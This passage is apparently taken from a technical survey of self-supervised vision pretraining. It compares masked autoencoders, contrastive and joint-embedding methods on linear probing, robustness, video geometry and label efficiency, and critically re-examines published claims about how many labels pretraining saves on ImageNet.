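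Suppose an encoder outputs two features, each either +1 or −1. The picture shows a cat when the two have the same sign and a dog when they differ, so the features fully determine the animal. But on a plot of the four combinations, the cats are at two opposite corners of a square and the dogs are at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A network with one hidden layer can separate them easily.

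Something similar happens in MAE. Retraining the encoder's last block raised accuracy to 81.0%, and retraining only the MLP inside that block raised it to 79.1%. The MLP moves no information between patches, yet retraining it closed about half of the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning. Much of the information the linear probe missed was therefore already in the tokens, in non-linear form.

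The encoder's last layers also seem to work partly on reconstruction. A ViT-L trained with a one-block decoder scored 65.5% with a linear probe, compared with 73.5% for an eight-block decoder. Fine-tuned accuracy was almost the same, at 84.8% and 84.9%. He and colleagues suspected, as Pixio's makers later did, that a shallow decoder leaves part of the reconstruction to the encoder's last blocks. Fine-tuning can repurpose those blocks, whereas linear probing leaves them unchanged.

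The gap in linear-probe scores depends heavily on what the network has to predict, not just on masking. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists scores of 68.0% for MAE and 78.9% for MILAN, which also hides patches but learns from CLIP, a network trained on captions.

### Three kinds of block

*MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2025) measured the k-NN accuracy of MAE's features after every block and how much each block helped reconstruction. Early blocks improved both. Middle blocks raised k-NN accuracy sharply but barely helped reconstruction. In the late blocks, reconstruction improved quickly while k-NN accuracy fell.

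The fall was steeper in larger encoders. Features from the last block of a ViT-H scored 58.1%, less than the 60.6% of a ViT-L half its size. Alkin and colleagues found the same pattern in data2vec 2.0, which predicts features, so pixel targets can't be the only cause. They attribute the fall to decoders that are small relative to the encoder.

They doubt that a larger decoder would solve the problem, because MAE did not improve with more than eight decoder blocks and another model with a deeper decoder still declined towards the end. Pixio's gains from a much deeper decoder have since weakened that argument.

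In a ViT-B, the decline is smaller. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) tracked images from ten ImageNet classes through the 12 blocks of a pretrained MAE. The classes overlapped at first, began to form clusters around the ninth or tenth block, and kept separating in later blocks. Even the tokens of single patches clustered by class, although the network was trained without labels.

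### Refining the late blocks

MIM-Refiner takes an encoder already pretrained on masked images and trains it for another 20 to 30 epochs with a contrastive loss. It attaches a small extra network, called a head, to each block in roughly the last third of the encoder, so that the good features in the middle blocks also receive a training signal.

Let $z_i$ be a head's output for image $i$, scaled to length 1, and $n_i$ the most similar vector in a queue of outputs from earlier batches. Each head minimises

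$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(n_i \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\exp(n_i \cdot z_i/\tau) + \sum_{j \neq i}\exp(z_j \cdot z_i/\tau)} .$$

This loss pulls an image's features towards those of its nearest neighbour, which is often a different photograph of the same kind of object. SimCLR instead pairs two views of one photograph.

| Encoder | k-NN before | k-NN after | Linear probe before | Linear probe after |
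|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-L | 60.6 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| MAE, ViT-H | 58.1 | 82.3 | 78.2 | 83.7 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-L | 51.8 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 83.5 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-H | 48.0 | 82.3 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

These linear probes can use features from the last four blocks, which helps explain why MAE starts from a higher score here than in its original paper.

Most of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss, and little from the heads on intermediate blocks. With a single head on the last block, the data2vec ViT-H reached 80.7% k-NN accuracy, and using 12 heads added only 1.6 points. Simply deleting the last few blocks helped little.

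Refinement hardly improves results after fine-tuning with all the labels. The data2vec ViT-L went from 86.6% to 86.7%, so refinement seems mainly to rearrange class information that the encoder already had. Segmentation with a frozen encoder also improved, from 33.6 to 37.3 on ADE20K for the MAE ViT-L, so the extra training did not sacrifice local detail in that case.

### Outlines and textures

Masked and contrastive training also lead to different attention patterns. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) mainly compares two ViT-B encoders, the contrastive MoCo v3 and the masked SimMIM. In MoCo v3's later layers, every patch attends to nearly the same places, usually the outline of the main object. In a photo of a dog, for example, a patch of sky and a patch of the dog's ear both attend to the dog. In SimMIM, each patch attends mostly to nearby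 or similar patches.

To measure this, they treated the attending patch $q$ and the patch it attends to, $k$, as random variables and computed

$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The value is zero if attention doesn't depend on which patch is attending. It was much lower for MoCo v3 than for SimMIM in the later layers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) proves a similar contrast for a specified model of the data: masked reconstruction learns diverse attention patterns, while contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

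Shared attention makes whole images easier to tell apart, because all the tokens shift together in a direction that depends on the object. It also makes the tokens within an image more alike. Park and colleagues conclude that contrastive encoders suit dense tasks poorly, but this isn't true of all methods that compare views, since DINO segments ADE20K better than MAE when both are frozen.

On photographs repainted with misleading textures, MoCo v3 relied more on shape than either SimMIM or a ViT trained on labels, while SimMIM relied more on texture. Fine-grained noise hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3. Training one network on a weighted sum of the two methods' losses gave better results than either loss alone, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning.

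The claim that masked encoders attend locally is less certain. Shrivastava and colleagues found that MAE's attention heads reach 80 to 120 pixels on average in every layer. Attention spread evenly over a 224-pixel image would average about 117 pixels, so many of these heads barely favour nearby patches. This is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' report that MAE behaves much like SimMIM. The contrast between the training methods is also a matter of degree. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) found notable similarity between the features of reconstruction-based and contrastive encoders.

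### Blur and missing patches

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned MAE on damaged images. On their ten classes, accuracy fell from 89.8% with the mildest blur to 80.8% with the strongest. They then removed the patches that had received the most attention. Accuracy stayed high with half the patches gone and was still 60.8% with 90% gone. Classifying images with missing patches resembles pretraining, in which the encoder never receives more than a quarter of the image.

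When the model classified a heavily blurred image correctly, its features still pointed in nearly the same direction as those of the clean image, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.92. For misclassified images, the average was 0.29.

The blur and occlusion tests did not include encoders pretrained in other ways, but Alkin and colleagues offer a partial comparison. They fine-tuned ViT-L encoders on ImageNet and averaged their accuracy over several sets of altered or unusual images. data2vec 2.0 scored 60.2% and iBOT 47.7%, a gap of 12.5 points, compared with 1.8 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

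This robustness depends on fine-tuning, however. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)*, fitted a linear probe to a frozen MAE ViT-B. It scored 55.4% on ordinary photographs but averaged only 15.0% across 15 types of damage, including blur, noise and fog. They pretrained the model for only 200 epochs, but such a large drop suggests that its features hold little stable class information that a linear layer can use. Even the fine-tuned MAE did poorly on artistic renditions of objects, which fits a bias towards texture.

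### Masked video models with 22 billion parameters

Most of these tests measure whether features identify what an image shows. In *Scaling 4D Representations*, Carreira, Gokay and colleagues (2024) tested mainly whether features capture geometry and motion. They trained a family of masked video autoencoders called 4DS, with 23 million to 21.5 billion parameters. The largest earlier masked video encoders had about 1 billion.

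SimpleMAE drops many of VideoMAE's refinements. It hides 95% of the video blocks at random, without tubes, and predicts raw pixel values. It inserts a grid of learned tokens before one of the encoder's last attention blocks instead of using a separate decoder. The remaining attention blocks fill in these tokens, and a linear layer turns them into pixels. The loss also covers the visible video blocks, although this had lowered accuracy for MAE and Pixio.

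The models trained on 170 million web videos, cut into 16-frame clips. Those with up to 3.8 billion parameters trained on 1 billion clips, and the largest trained on 2 billion clips.

Carreira and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained a small attention-based network for each task. Four of the tasks were recovering the camera's movement through a house, tracking a point through a clip, estimating depth indoors, and tracking vehicles and other objects on a road. The others were recognizing actions in Something-Something-v2 and in Kinetics-700, an expanded version of Kinetics-400. Lower scores are better for camera pose and depth.

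| Encoder | Parameters | Camera pose error | Point tracking | Depth error | Object tracking | Something-Something-v2 | Kinetics-700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 1.89 | 39.9 | 0.091 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 65.4 |
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 0.34 | 78.0 | 0.102 | 74.9 | 68.9 | 57.0 |
| VideoMAE | 0.6 billion | 0.30 | 77.1 | 0.103 | 74.6 | 64.2 | 54.5 |
| 4DS | 23 million | 0.73 | 75.9 | 0.205 | 69.6 | 39.9 | 28.1 |
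| 4DS | 0.3 billion | 0.33 | 81.5 | 0.123 | 75.9 | 57.6 | 45.2 |
| 4DS | 1.8 billion | 0.27 | 82.7 | 0.101 | 77.4 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| 4DS | 3.8 billion | 0.27 | 82.4 | 0.095 | 78.0 | 64.3 | 54.4 |
| 4DS | 21.5 billion | 0.24 | 83.4 | 0.084 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 58.0 |

The largest 4DS model had the best score on all four geometry and motion tasks. Between the 1.8 and 21.5 billion parameter models, the camera error fell by 11% and the depth error by 17%. Some of this improvement may come from data, since the largest model trained on twice as many clips. At a fixed 3.8 billion parameters, training on 1 billion clips instead of 250 million cut the depth error from 0.139 to 0.094.

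Action recognition also improved with size, by almost six points on both datasets over the same range, but it started from a much lower level. With 21.5 billion parameters, 4DS still trailed a V-JEPA model one thirty-fourth its size on Something-Something-v2. On Kinetics-700, where appearance matters more, it trailed DINOv2 by seven points. Fine-tuning raised the largest model to V-JEPA's level on Something-Something-v2, at 72.9%, but left its Kinetics-700 result almost unchanged.

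V-JEPA, which predicts features, and VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, are the same size in this comparison. They score similarly on geometry and tracking, but V-JEPA leads by 4.7 and 2.5 points on the action datasets. Their training videos differ, but the pattern suggests that the prediction target affects recognition more than geometry. DINOv2 does poorly on camera pose and tracking because it processes each frame separately.

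The best layer also depended on the task. Features from 95% of the way through the network (block 60 of 64 in the largest model) worked well for geometry and tracking. For recognising actions, Carreira and colleagues took features from 75% of the way through (block 48). This fits the block-by-block results for images, in which class information peaks before the end.

A small model can gain some of the benefit by learning from a large one. A 91-million-parameter model trained to match the features of the 3.8-billion-parameter model had a depth error of 0.121 and a Kinetics-700 accuracy of 46.4%, compared with 0.165 and 35.7% for the same network trained on pixels.

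### When most of the variation is background

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that reconstruction devotes an encoder's capacity to whatever varies most between images, which often has little to do with the objects in them.

In a simple example, pictures differ in only two ways. The brightness of the background, $b$, has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the animal shown. The animal's shape, $s$, is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so its variance is 1. If the encoder can keep only one number, keeping $b$ leaves an average squared error of 1, compared with 100 for keeping $s$, so training leads it to keep $b$. The reconstruction then captures over 99% of the variation, but the features can't distinguish a cat from a dog.

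Training a linear encoder and decoder to reconstruct images amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Balestriero and LeCun prove that a linear network can be optimal for both reconstruction and classification only if the leading directions of the images and of the labels span the same space.

"Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception" tested networks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A network trained on only the high-variance directions of the images, which contain 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy. One trained on only the low-variance directions, with about 20% of the variance, reached 55%. The mismatch between the features useful for reconstructing images and those useful for classifying them increased with backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution.

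The theory also predicts slow training, because a network learns low-variance directions last. This fits the finding that MAE's linear-probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 epochs. In another test, two autoencoders reconstructed images equally well, but one scored about 50% on ten ImageNet classes and the other, which was also trained with a classification loss, scored almost 90%. Features can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for classification even when reconstruction error is the same.

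Masking can help because it can change which directions an encoder keeps. Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding equal Gaussian noise in every direction cannot do this. However, the best mask depends on the dataset, and most masks did harm on simple images of digits.

"Uninformative" is too strong a word for features that give 45% accuracy when chance is 0.5%. A large encoder may also have room for both kinds of information. Pixio supports part of the theory, since a deeper decoder and larger masks greatly improved its k-NN accuracy without any change to the pixel loss. The theory's tests equate perception with classification, so they don't cover Pixio's strong results on depth estimation.

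### When comparing views beats reconstruction

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when each approach discards the right information. They assumed linear networks and data made up of signal components and separate components of irrelevant Gaussian noise. Joint embedding trains the features of two altered copies of an input to agree, while requiring the features to vary and to be uncorrelated.

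In the simplest case, with independent components and unlimited data, their solutions reduce to a ranking. If a component has variance $v$ and the alterations add variance $a$ to it, the encoder keeps the components with the highest values of

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+a}, \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+a} .$$

If the alterations in the cats and dogs example change the background brightness with a variance of 100 but don't change the shape, the background scores 50 under reconstruction and the shape scores 1, so reconstruction still keeps the background. Under joint embedding, the scores are 0.5 and 1, so it keeps the shape. Reconstruction would switch to the shape only if the alterations added a variance of more than 9,900 to the background brightness.

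Reconstruction can do better than joint embedding when the irrelevant part of the input has low variance. Suppose the background has a variance of 0.25, and the alterations leave it alone but distort the shape with a variance of 0.5. Reconstruction scores the background at 0.25 and the shape at 0.67, so it keeps the shape. Joint embedding scores them at 1 and 0.67, so it keeps the irrelevant background.

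In general, as in these cases, joint embedding can work with less carefully chosen alterations than reconstruction when irrelevant features are large, and the reverse is true when they are small. More data can't make up for badly chosen alterations in either method, although it can in supervised learning. Uniform Gaussian noise doesn't help reconstruction because $a$ is then the same for every component, so the one with the largest $v$ still ranks first.

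In experiments, DINO and BYOL, another method that compares views, coped much better than MAE with severely corrupted images.

Which information is irrelevant depends on the task. The texture of a lawn is irrelevant to identifying a dog's breed, but it looks finer with distance, which is a clue to depth. Pixio's weak recognition and strong depth estimation could both follow from this, but that is an explanation after the fact, since nobody has measured the relevant variances for depth. V-JEPA 2.1's dense features also show that predicting features can preserve geometry when the loss is designed for it. The analysis includes no predictor, so it describes DINO more closely than the JEPA models.

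### Masks that create hidden pairs

Zhang and colleagues argue that masked reconstruction is already a kind of contrastive learning. Suppose photographs of two different cars have nearly identical wheels, and the mask hides the wheels in both. The network has to produce nearly the same pixels from two different visible parts, so training pushes its outputs for those parts closer together. Although nobody paired the two visible parts, they act like a pair of views in contrastive learning.

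Their theorem assumes that, for the decoder in use, some encoder exists with which it could rebuild its input with an average error of $\varepsilon$. Let $h$ be the encoder and decoder together, and $x_1$ and $x_1^+$ two visible parts that share a hidden part. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} \geq -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x_1)^\top h(x_1^+)\big] - \varepsilon + \text{constant}.$$

The loss can be low only if the outputs for such pairs are similar. If the decoder also preserves distances to within a fixed factor, a similar bound holds for the encoder's features.

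Pixel targets prevent complete collapse, but the features may still use only a few dimensions. If every image consisted of one patch repeated, an encoder could represent each image with a single number and still allow perfect reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues found that the effective number of dimensions fell during MAE training, and added a loss term that penalises similarity between unrelated images. This raised the linear-probe accuracy of a ViT-L from 62.2% to 65.8%, while fine-tuned accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.2%. MIM-Refiner likewise changed how the features are arranged, which helped the probe but made almost no difference to fine-tuning.

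The theory also explains why the mask ratio has a best value. Hiding more of each image creates more pairs and links more images of the same class. But if too little remains visible, a car and a truck may look the same, and training pulls different classes together. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with two classes that share few patches, the bound on classification error is lowest at a ratio between 50% and 100%. An estimate from 2,000 photographs put the best ratio near 80%, close to MAE's 75%. The theory is also consistent with the higher ratios that suit video, whose frames are repetitive.

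Recent pixel-trained models are harder to explain this way. Pixio improved greatly when larger squares were hidden at the same mask ratio, so performance depends heavily on more than the ratio. The guarantee also covers only classification, where these models are weakest. It doesn't explain why 4DS improves at estimating camera pose. If anything, giving similar features to similar cars photographed from different positions should make the camera's position harder to recover.

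## How many labelled images does pretraining save on ImageNet?

Suppose a pretrained network reaches a given accuracy with $n$ labelled images, and a network without pretraining needs $m$. The label saving at that accuracy is $m/n$, so a saving of 5 means pretraining cuts the number of labels needed to a fifth. The same ratio can compare two pretraining methods. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, subtract 1 from the ratio, so their measure is zero when pretraining saves no labels.

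The number of labelled images that pretraining saves depends on the target accuracy. The saving is infinite if a network without pretraining can't reach that accuracy with any number of labels.

ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 labelled images for each of its 1,000 classes. Ten percent of the labels is about 128 images per class, and 1% is about 13. Five images per class is 5,000 labels, or 0.4% of the total, and one image per class is 1,000 labels, or 0.08%.

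### A worked example from CPC v2

*Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracy with seven different amounts of labelled data, enough to estimate how many labels pretraining saves. Its model, CPC v2, has a much larger encoder than the original CPC. It predicts the features of patches from all four directions instead of only from above, and it randomly alters the colours and shapes in each patch to make low-level cues less useful. With all the labels, these changes raised linear-probe accuracy from 48.7% to 71.5%.

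At each budget, they trained one network directly on pixels and another on CPC v2's features, then fine-tuned the second network together with the encoder. The first two accuracy columns are their results, and the last two columns are estimates interpolated between neighbouring budgets on a logarithmic scale.

| Labels used | Accuracy from pixels | Accuracy with CPC v2 | Labels needed from pixels to match CPC v2 | Saving |
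|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.1 | 52.7 | 5.7% | 5.7 |
| 2% | 34.8 | 60.4 | 8.8% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 50.6 | 68.1 | 16% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 62.5 | 73.1 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 70.3 | 76.7 | 57% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 81.2 | more than 100% | more than 2 |
| 100% | 80.2 | 83.4 | more than 100% | more than 1 |

With 1% of the labels, the pretrained network reached 52.7% accuracy. The network trained on pixels reached 50.6% with 5% of the labels and 62.5% with 10%, so it would need slightly more than 5% to match the pretrained network. Hénaff and colleagues reported a fivefold saving in labels because they compared only the label fractions they had tested.

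The ratio falls as the label budget grows, but the number of labels saved rises. Pretraining saves about 60,000 labels at 1% of ImageNet's labels and about 470,000 at 20%, where the ratio is half as large.

The pretrained network has more than 500 million parameters, and the one trained on pixels has about 60 million. Hénaff and colleagues also trained the larger design on labels alone, and it scored 80.3% with the full labelled set, so size doesn't explain the pretrained network's advantage there. They did not report the same check for small labelled sets.

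### Does the saving disappear with enough labels?

Some early experiments suggested that pretraining reduces the number of labelled images needed. *Selfie* (2019), a masked-prediction method, trains a convolutional network to choose which of several candidate patches fills a gap in an image. This pretraining helped a ResNet-50 greatly with 10% of the ImageNet labels or fewer, but added 1.4 points with 20% of the labels and 0.1 with all of them.

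Newell and Deng found the same pattern with computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of object, for which they could produce as many labels as they wanted. They pretrained networks with four methods and fine-tuned them on increasingly large labelled sets. As the sets grew, the benefit of pretraining vanished while accuracy was still rising. They concluded that pretraining mainly reduces overfitting to small labelled sets and does little to help a network fit large ones.

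CPC v2 and the masked autoencoder (MAE) don't fit this pattern, since both beat training from scratch with all the ImageNet labels, CPC v2 by 3.2 points. Network size may explain the difference. Newell and Deng used small networks, and found that the saving was always greater with the larger of their two designs. MAE's gain also grew with network size. For a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, 1.28 million labels may still be a small set.

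### Masked Siamese Networks

SimCLRv2, a larger successor to SimCLR, reached 74.9% accuracy in 2020 with 1% of the ImageNet labels, using a network of 795 million parameters. Assran, Caron and colleagues (2022) passed this with 86 million parameters in *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning*. Their method, MSN, trains an encoder to give a partly hidden photograph the same overall representation as the complete one. Unlike I-JEPA, which Mahmoud Assran later led the work on, MSN doesn't predict hidden patches.

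1. The training program makes a target view of a photograph and 11 other views, called anchors. One anchor is 224 pixels wide and the other ten are small crops 96 pixels wide.
2. It removes patches at random from the large anchor, 30% of them for a ViT-B/16 and 70% for the largest model.
3. The encoder processes the patches that remain in each anchor. A moving-average copy of the encoder processes the complete target view.
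4. The program compares the class token of each view with 1,024 learned prototypes and turns the similarities into a probability distribution.
5. Training pulls each anchor's distribution towards the target's.

For image $i$, let $t_i$ be the target's distribution and $a_{i,m}$ the distribution of its anchor $m$. With $B$ images in a batch and $M$ anchors for each, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{BM}\sum_{i,m} H(t_i, a_{i,m}) - \lambda H(\bar{a}),$$

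where $H(t_i, a_{i,m})$ is the cross-entropy, $\bar{a}$ is the average of all the anchor distributions and $H(\bar{a})$ is its entropy. The entropy term encourages the network to use all the prototypes. An encoder with the same output for every image could satisfy it only by spreading its probability evenly. The program sharpens the targets so that they are never even, and that solution would therefore leave a mismatch between anchors and targets.

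MSN is similar to DINO, but adds random masks and prevents collapse differently. To separate the effects of masks and crops, Assran and colleagues trained simpler versions of a ViT-B/16 and tested them with 1% of the labels. Accuracy was 49.3% with one large unmasked anchor, 52.3% with a masked one, and 59.8% with a masked anchor and a small crop.

MSN depends on hand-chosen alterations as well as masking, as SimCLR does. When the anchor was a masked copy of the target view, accuracy fell to 7.0%, because the network could match the two by their colours. Changing the colours of the two independently raised accuracy to 48.7%.

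### Results with one to thirteen labels per class

Assran and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen features for every encoder except MAE. For MAE they usually retrained the last block too, which worked better. They left MAE frozen when there was only one image per class, and in all tests of its ViT-H. Results for one, two or five images per class are averages over three random choices of labelled images.

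| Encoder | 1 per class | 2 per class | 5 per class | About 13 per class (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 51.1 |
| MAE, ViT-L/16 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 42.3 | 59.4 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 11.6 | 18.6 | 32.8 | 46.7 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 61.4 | 67.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 45.8 | 55.9 | 64.6 | 70.0 |
| iBOT, ViT-B/16 | 46.1 | 56.2 | 64.7 | 69.7 |
| MSN, ViT-B/16 | 49.8 | 58.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
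| MSN, ViT-B/8 | 55.1 | 64.9 | 71.6 | not reported |
| MSN, ViT-B/4 | 54.3 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| MSN, ViT-L/7 | 57.1 | 66.4 | 72.1 | 75.1 |

MSN's ViT-B/4 scored 72.4% with 5,000 labels and 75.7% with 1% of ImageNet's labels, while its ViT-L/7 scored 72.1% and 75.1%.

Much of MSN's lead over iBOT comes from smaller patches. When both used ViT-B/16, MSN led by 3.7 points with one image per class and by 0.8 with five, but trailed by 0.2 with 1% of the labels. Shrinking MSN's patches from 16 pixels to 4 added 6.2 points with 1% of the labels, but also increased the number of patches per image from 196 to 3,136.

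Comparing MSN with the network that Hénaff and colleagues trained from scratch on pixels gives a rough estimate of how many labels pretraining saves. By interpolation, their network would need about 93,000 labels to reach the 57.1% accuracy that MSN's ViT-L/7 reached with 1,000, or about 90 times as many. For MSN's ViT-B/4, the ratio is about 70 with five images per class and 50 with 1% of the labels. These estimates are much less reliable than those for CPC v2 because the networks and training recipes are several years apart, and a better supervised recipe would lower them.

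### Is it really 100 times fewer labels than MAE?

Assran and colleagues wrote that MSN performs well with 100 times fewer labels than masked autoencoders (MAE), but did not say which results they were comparing. The pair in their paper that best fits the claim is MSN's ViT-B/4, which scored 75.7% with 1% of the labels, and MAE's ViT-H/14, which scored 76.6% with all of them.

But that MAE score comes from a linear probe, which greatly understates what MAE can do with 1.28 million labels. After fine-tuning, the same design reaches 86.9%. A 100-fold saving in labels is therefore defensible only if the encoder stays frozen.

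Retraining MAE's last block reduces MSN's saving in labelled images to a factor of about 11, roughly a tenth of the published claim. With ViT-B/16 encoders, MSN reached 49.8% accuracy with one image per class, while MAE reached 40.5% with five and 51.1% with about 13. By interpolation, MAE would need between 11 and 12 images per class to match MSN. Comparing MSN's ViT-L/7 with MAE's ViT-L/16 also gives a factor of about 11.

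The saving disappears with all the ImageNet labels and full fine-tuning. In that setting, MAE's ViT-B/16 scored 83.6% and MSN's scored 83.4%.

### Why pixel reconstruction needs more labels

MSN's lead over the other ViT-B/16 encoder shrinks as labels are added, from 41.6 points with one image per class to 25.0 with five and 18.4 with about 13. An encoder trained with a reconstruction loss keeps a lot of information unrelated to an object's class, and a classifier needs labelled examples to learn to ignore it.

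In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the background's brightness has a variance of 100 and the animal's shape is +1 or −1. Suppose the encoder keeps both numbers, and a classifier with one labelled cat and one labelled dog gives each new picture the label of the closer example. Brightness dominates the distances, so if it follows a bell curve, the classifier is right only about 52% of the time. With hundreds of labelled pictures, a linear classifier can learn to ignore brightness and make almost no mistakes. If the encoder had kept only the shape, one labelled picture of each animal would have been enough.

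Newell and Deng saw a similar effect with a variational autoencoder, an older kind of network that compresses and reconstructs images. Pretraining with it saved fewer labels as they added variation in texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting. They suggest the autoencoder had to store more details irrelevant to the task, while contrastive methods could learn to ignore them.

Another problem with MAE is that much of its class information is in a form a linear layer can't use. Retraining the last block helps, but in a ViT-L that block has about 12.6 million weights, which is a lot to fit with a few thousand labels. Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches on MAE's ViT-L/16.

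| Images per class | Encoder frozen | Last block retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.1 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 35.7 | 42.3 |
| About 13 | 48.6 | 59.4 |

With two images per class, retraining the block did more harm than good. By 13 images per class, it added almost 11 points.

Retraining the last block of the ViT-H reduced accuracy to chance at all three budgets. Assran and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But an overfitted network would usually still do better than chance with 13 images per class, so the training settings may have been unsuitable. The scores for MAE's largest model may therefore be too low.

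If the main problem is how the features are arranged, rearranging them without labels should help. Alkin and colleagues do this by refining the pretrained model with a short contrastive stage. Their method turned a ViT-H pretrained by masked prediction into the best low-shot classifier yet among models pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

### Newer encoders with 1% and 10% of the labels

The encoders below all learned from ImageNet-1K photographs without labels.

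| Encoder | Network | Encoder during the test | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | last block retrained | 51.1 | not reported |
| MAE | ViT-L/16 | last block retrained | 59.4 | not reported |
| I-JEPA, 100 epochs | ViT-B/16 | frozen | 57.5 | 63.0 |
| N-JEPA, 100 epochs | ViT-B/16 | frozen | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| I-JEPA, 500 epochs | ViT-L/16 | frozen | 66.9 | not reported |
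| DINO | ViT-B/16 | fine-tuned | 64.4 | 76.3 |
| iBOT | ViT-B/16 | fine-tuned | 68.5 | 78.1 |
| SOP | ViT-B/16 | fine-tuned | 69.5 | 78.4 |

N-JEPA is I-JEPA with noisy position embeddings. Qiu and colleagues trained both models in the table for only 100 epochs with small batches, so their scores are probably well below what the methods can reach. The noise helped more when labels were scarce, adding 2.5 points with 1% of the labels and 3.1 with 10%, compared with 1.5 with all of them.

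*Self-Organizing Visual Prototypes for Non-Parametric Representation Learning* (Silva, Pedrini and Ramírez Rivera, 2025) introduces SOP, which keeps iBOT's combination of views and masked patches but replaces the learned prototypes with groups of similar features stored from earlier batches. With a ViT-B, SOP beat iBOT by 1.0 point at 1% of the labels and by 0.3 at 10%. With a ViT-S, it gained 0.2 points at 1% and nothing at 10%. At this size and with this pretraining data, the new prototypes brought little improvement over iBOT, which dates from 2021.

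Silva and colleagues also list DeiT, a ViT-B/16 pretrained with all the ImageNet labels, at 75.6% after fine-tuning with 1% of the labels and 81.4% with 10%. This pretraining saves no labels, but the scores show how well the same design can do when its features already separate the classes. iBOT scores 7.1 points lower than DeiT with 1% of the labels and 3.3 points lower with 10%.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to help with 13 images per class. Assran and colleagues kept DINO and iBOT frozen and measured 67.0% and 69.7%, both higher than the fine-tuned scores in this table. Different groups ran the tests, so their training settings may partly explain the differences.

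Among recent methods that predict hidden patches without comparing views, Lowe and colleagues found that Bootleg performed best after full fine-tuning with either 1% or 100% of the labels. Its lead was smaller than with frozen features, and they note that their fine-tuning recipe had been optimised for MAE. This suggests that some of MAE's weakness with few labels comes from how researchers adapt it.

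### Using the labels during pretraining

If some labels are available from the start, a network can learn from them and from the unlabelled images at the same time. In 2026, Munia and colleagues compared the usual two-stage training with minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$, the sum of a self-supervised loss on all the images and a supervised loss on the labelled ones. They did not use ImageNet. Their main classification results come from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

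On CIFAR-10 with all the labels, joint training raised accuracy from 59.2% to 83.4% for MAE and from 50.9% to 91.0% for a method that learns by colouring greyscale images. These gains persisted with fewer labels. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR gained less from joint training.

The comparison is uneven, however, because Munia and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear layer on the labels in the two-stage version, but used the labels to update the whole encoder in joint training. Much of the difference may therefore be the usual gap between a linear probe and fine-tuning, which would also explain why MAE gained so much.

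Their object detection experiments avoid this problem because both versions updated the encoder. For most methods, the difference was less than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. But joint training was much faster, taking 4.3 hours instead of 21.3 with DINO and 10% of the labels. That advantage shrinks if several tasks can share one pretrained encoder.

Joint training can also perform worse than two-stage training. On chest X-rays with all the labels, a method that predicts how far an image has been rotated scored 0.92 for segmentation when trained in two stages and 0.59 when trained jointly. Munia and colleagues suggest that features suited to detecting rotation conflict with those needed to locate organs.

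The evidence on ImageNet itself is older. VIVI, for example, improved when it trained on video and 10% of the ImageNet labels together. Hénaff and colleagues also cite a 2019 system that combined rotation prediction with several ways of learning from a classifier's own predictions. With 10% of the labels, its top five predictions included the correct class 91.2% of the time, the same as for CPC v2, so neither approach has a clear lead in label efficiency.

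### What the label count leaves out

All the encoders in these tables benefited from the way people selected and balanced ImageNet's photographs, even though pretraining didn't use the class names. Newell and Deng acknowledge that their pretrained networks had an advantage because they learned from exactly the kind of image used in the test. Some methods also suit a balanced collection particularly well. MSN's entropy term, for instance, rewards using the prototypes equally, which is reasonable when all classes are equally common.

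The labelled sets are also balanced, so the label count leaves out the work of finding an example of every class. One image per class comes to 1,000 labels, but someone labelling random photographs from a balanced collection would need about 7,500 labels, on average, before each of the 1,000 classes had appeared at least once.

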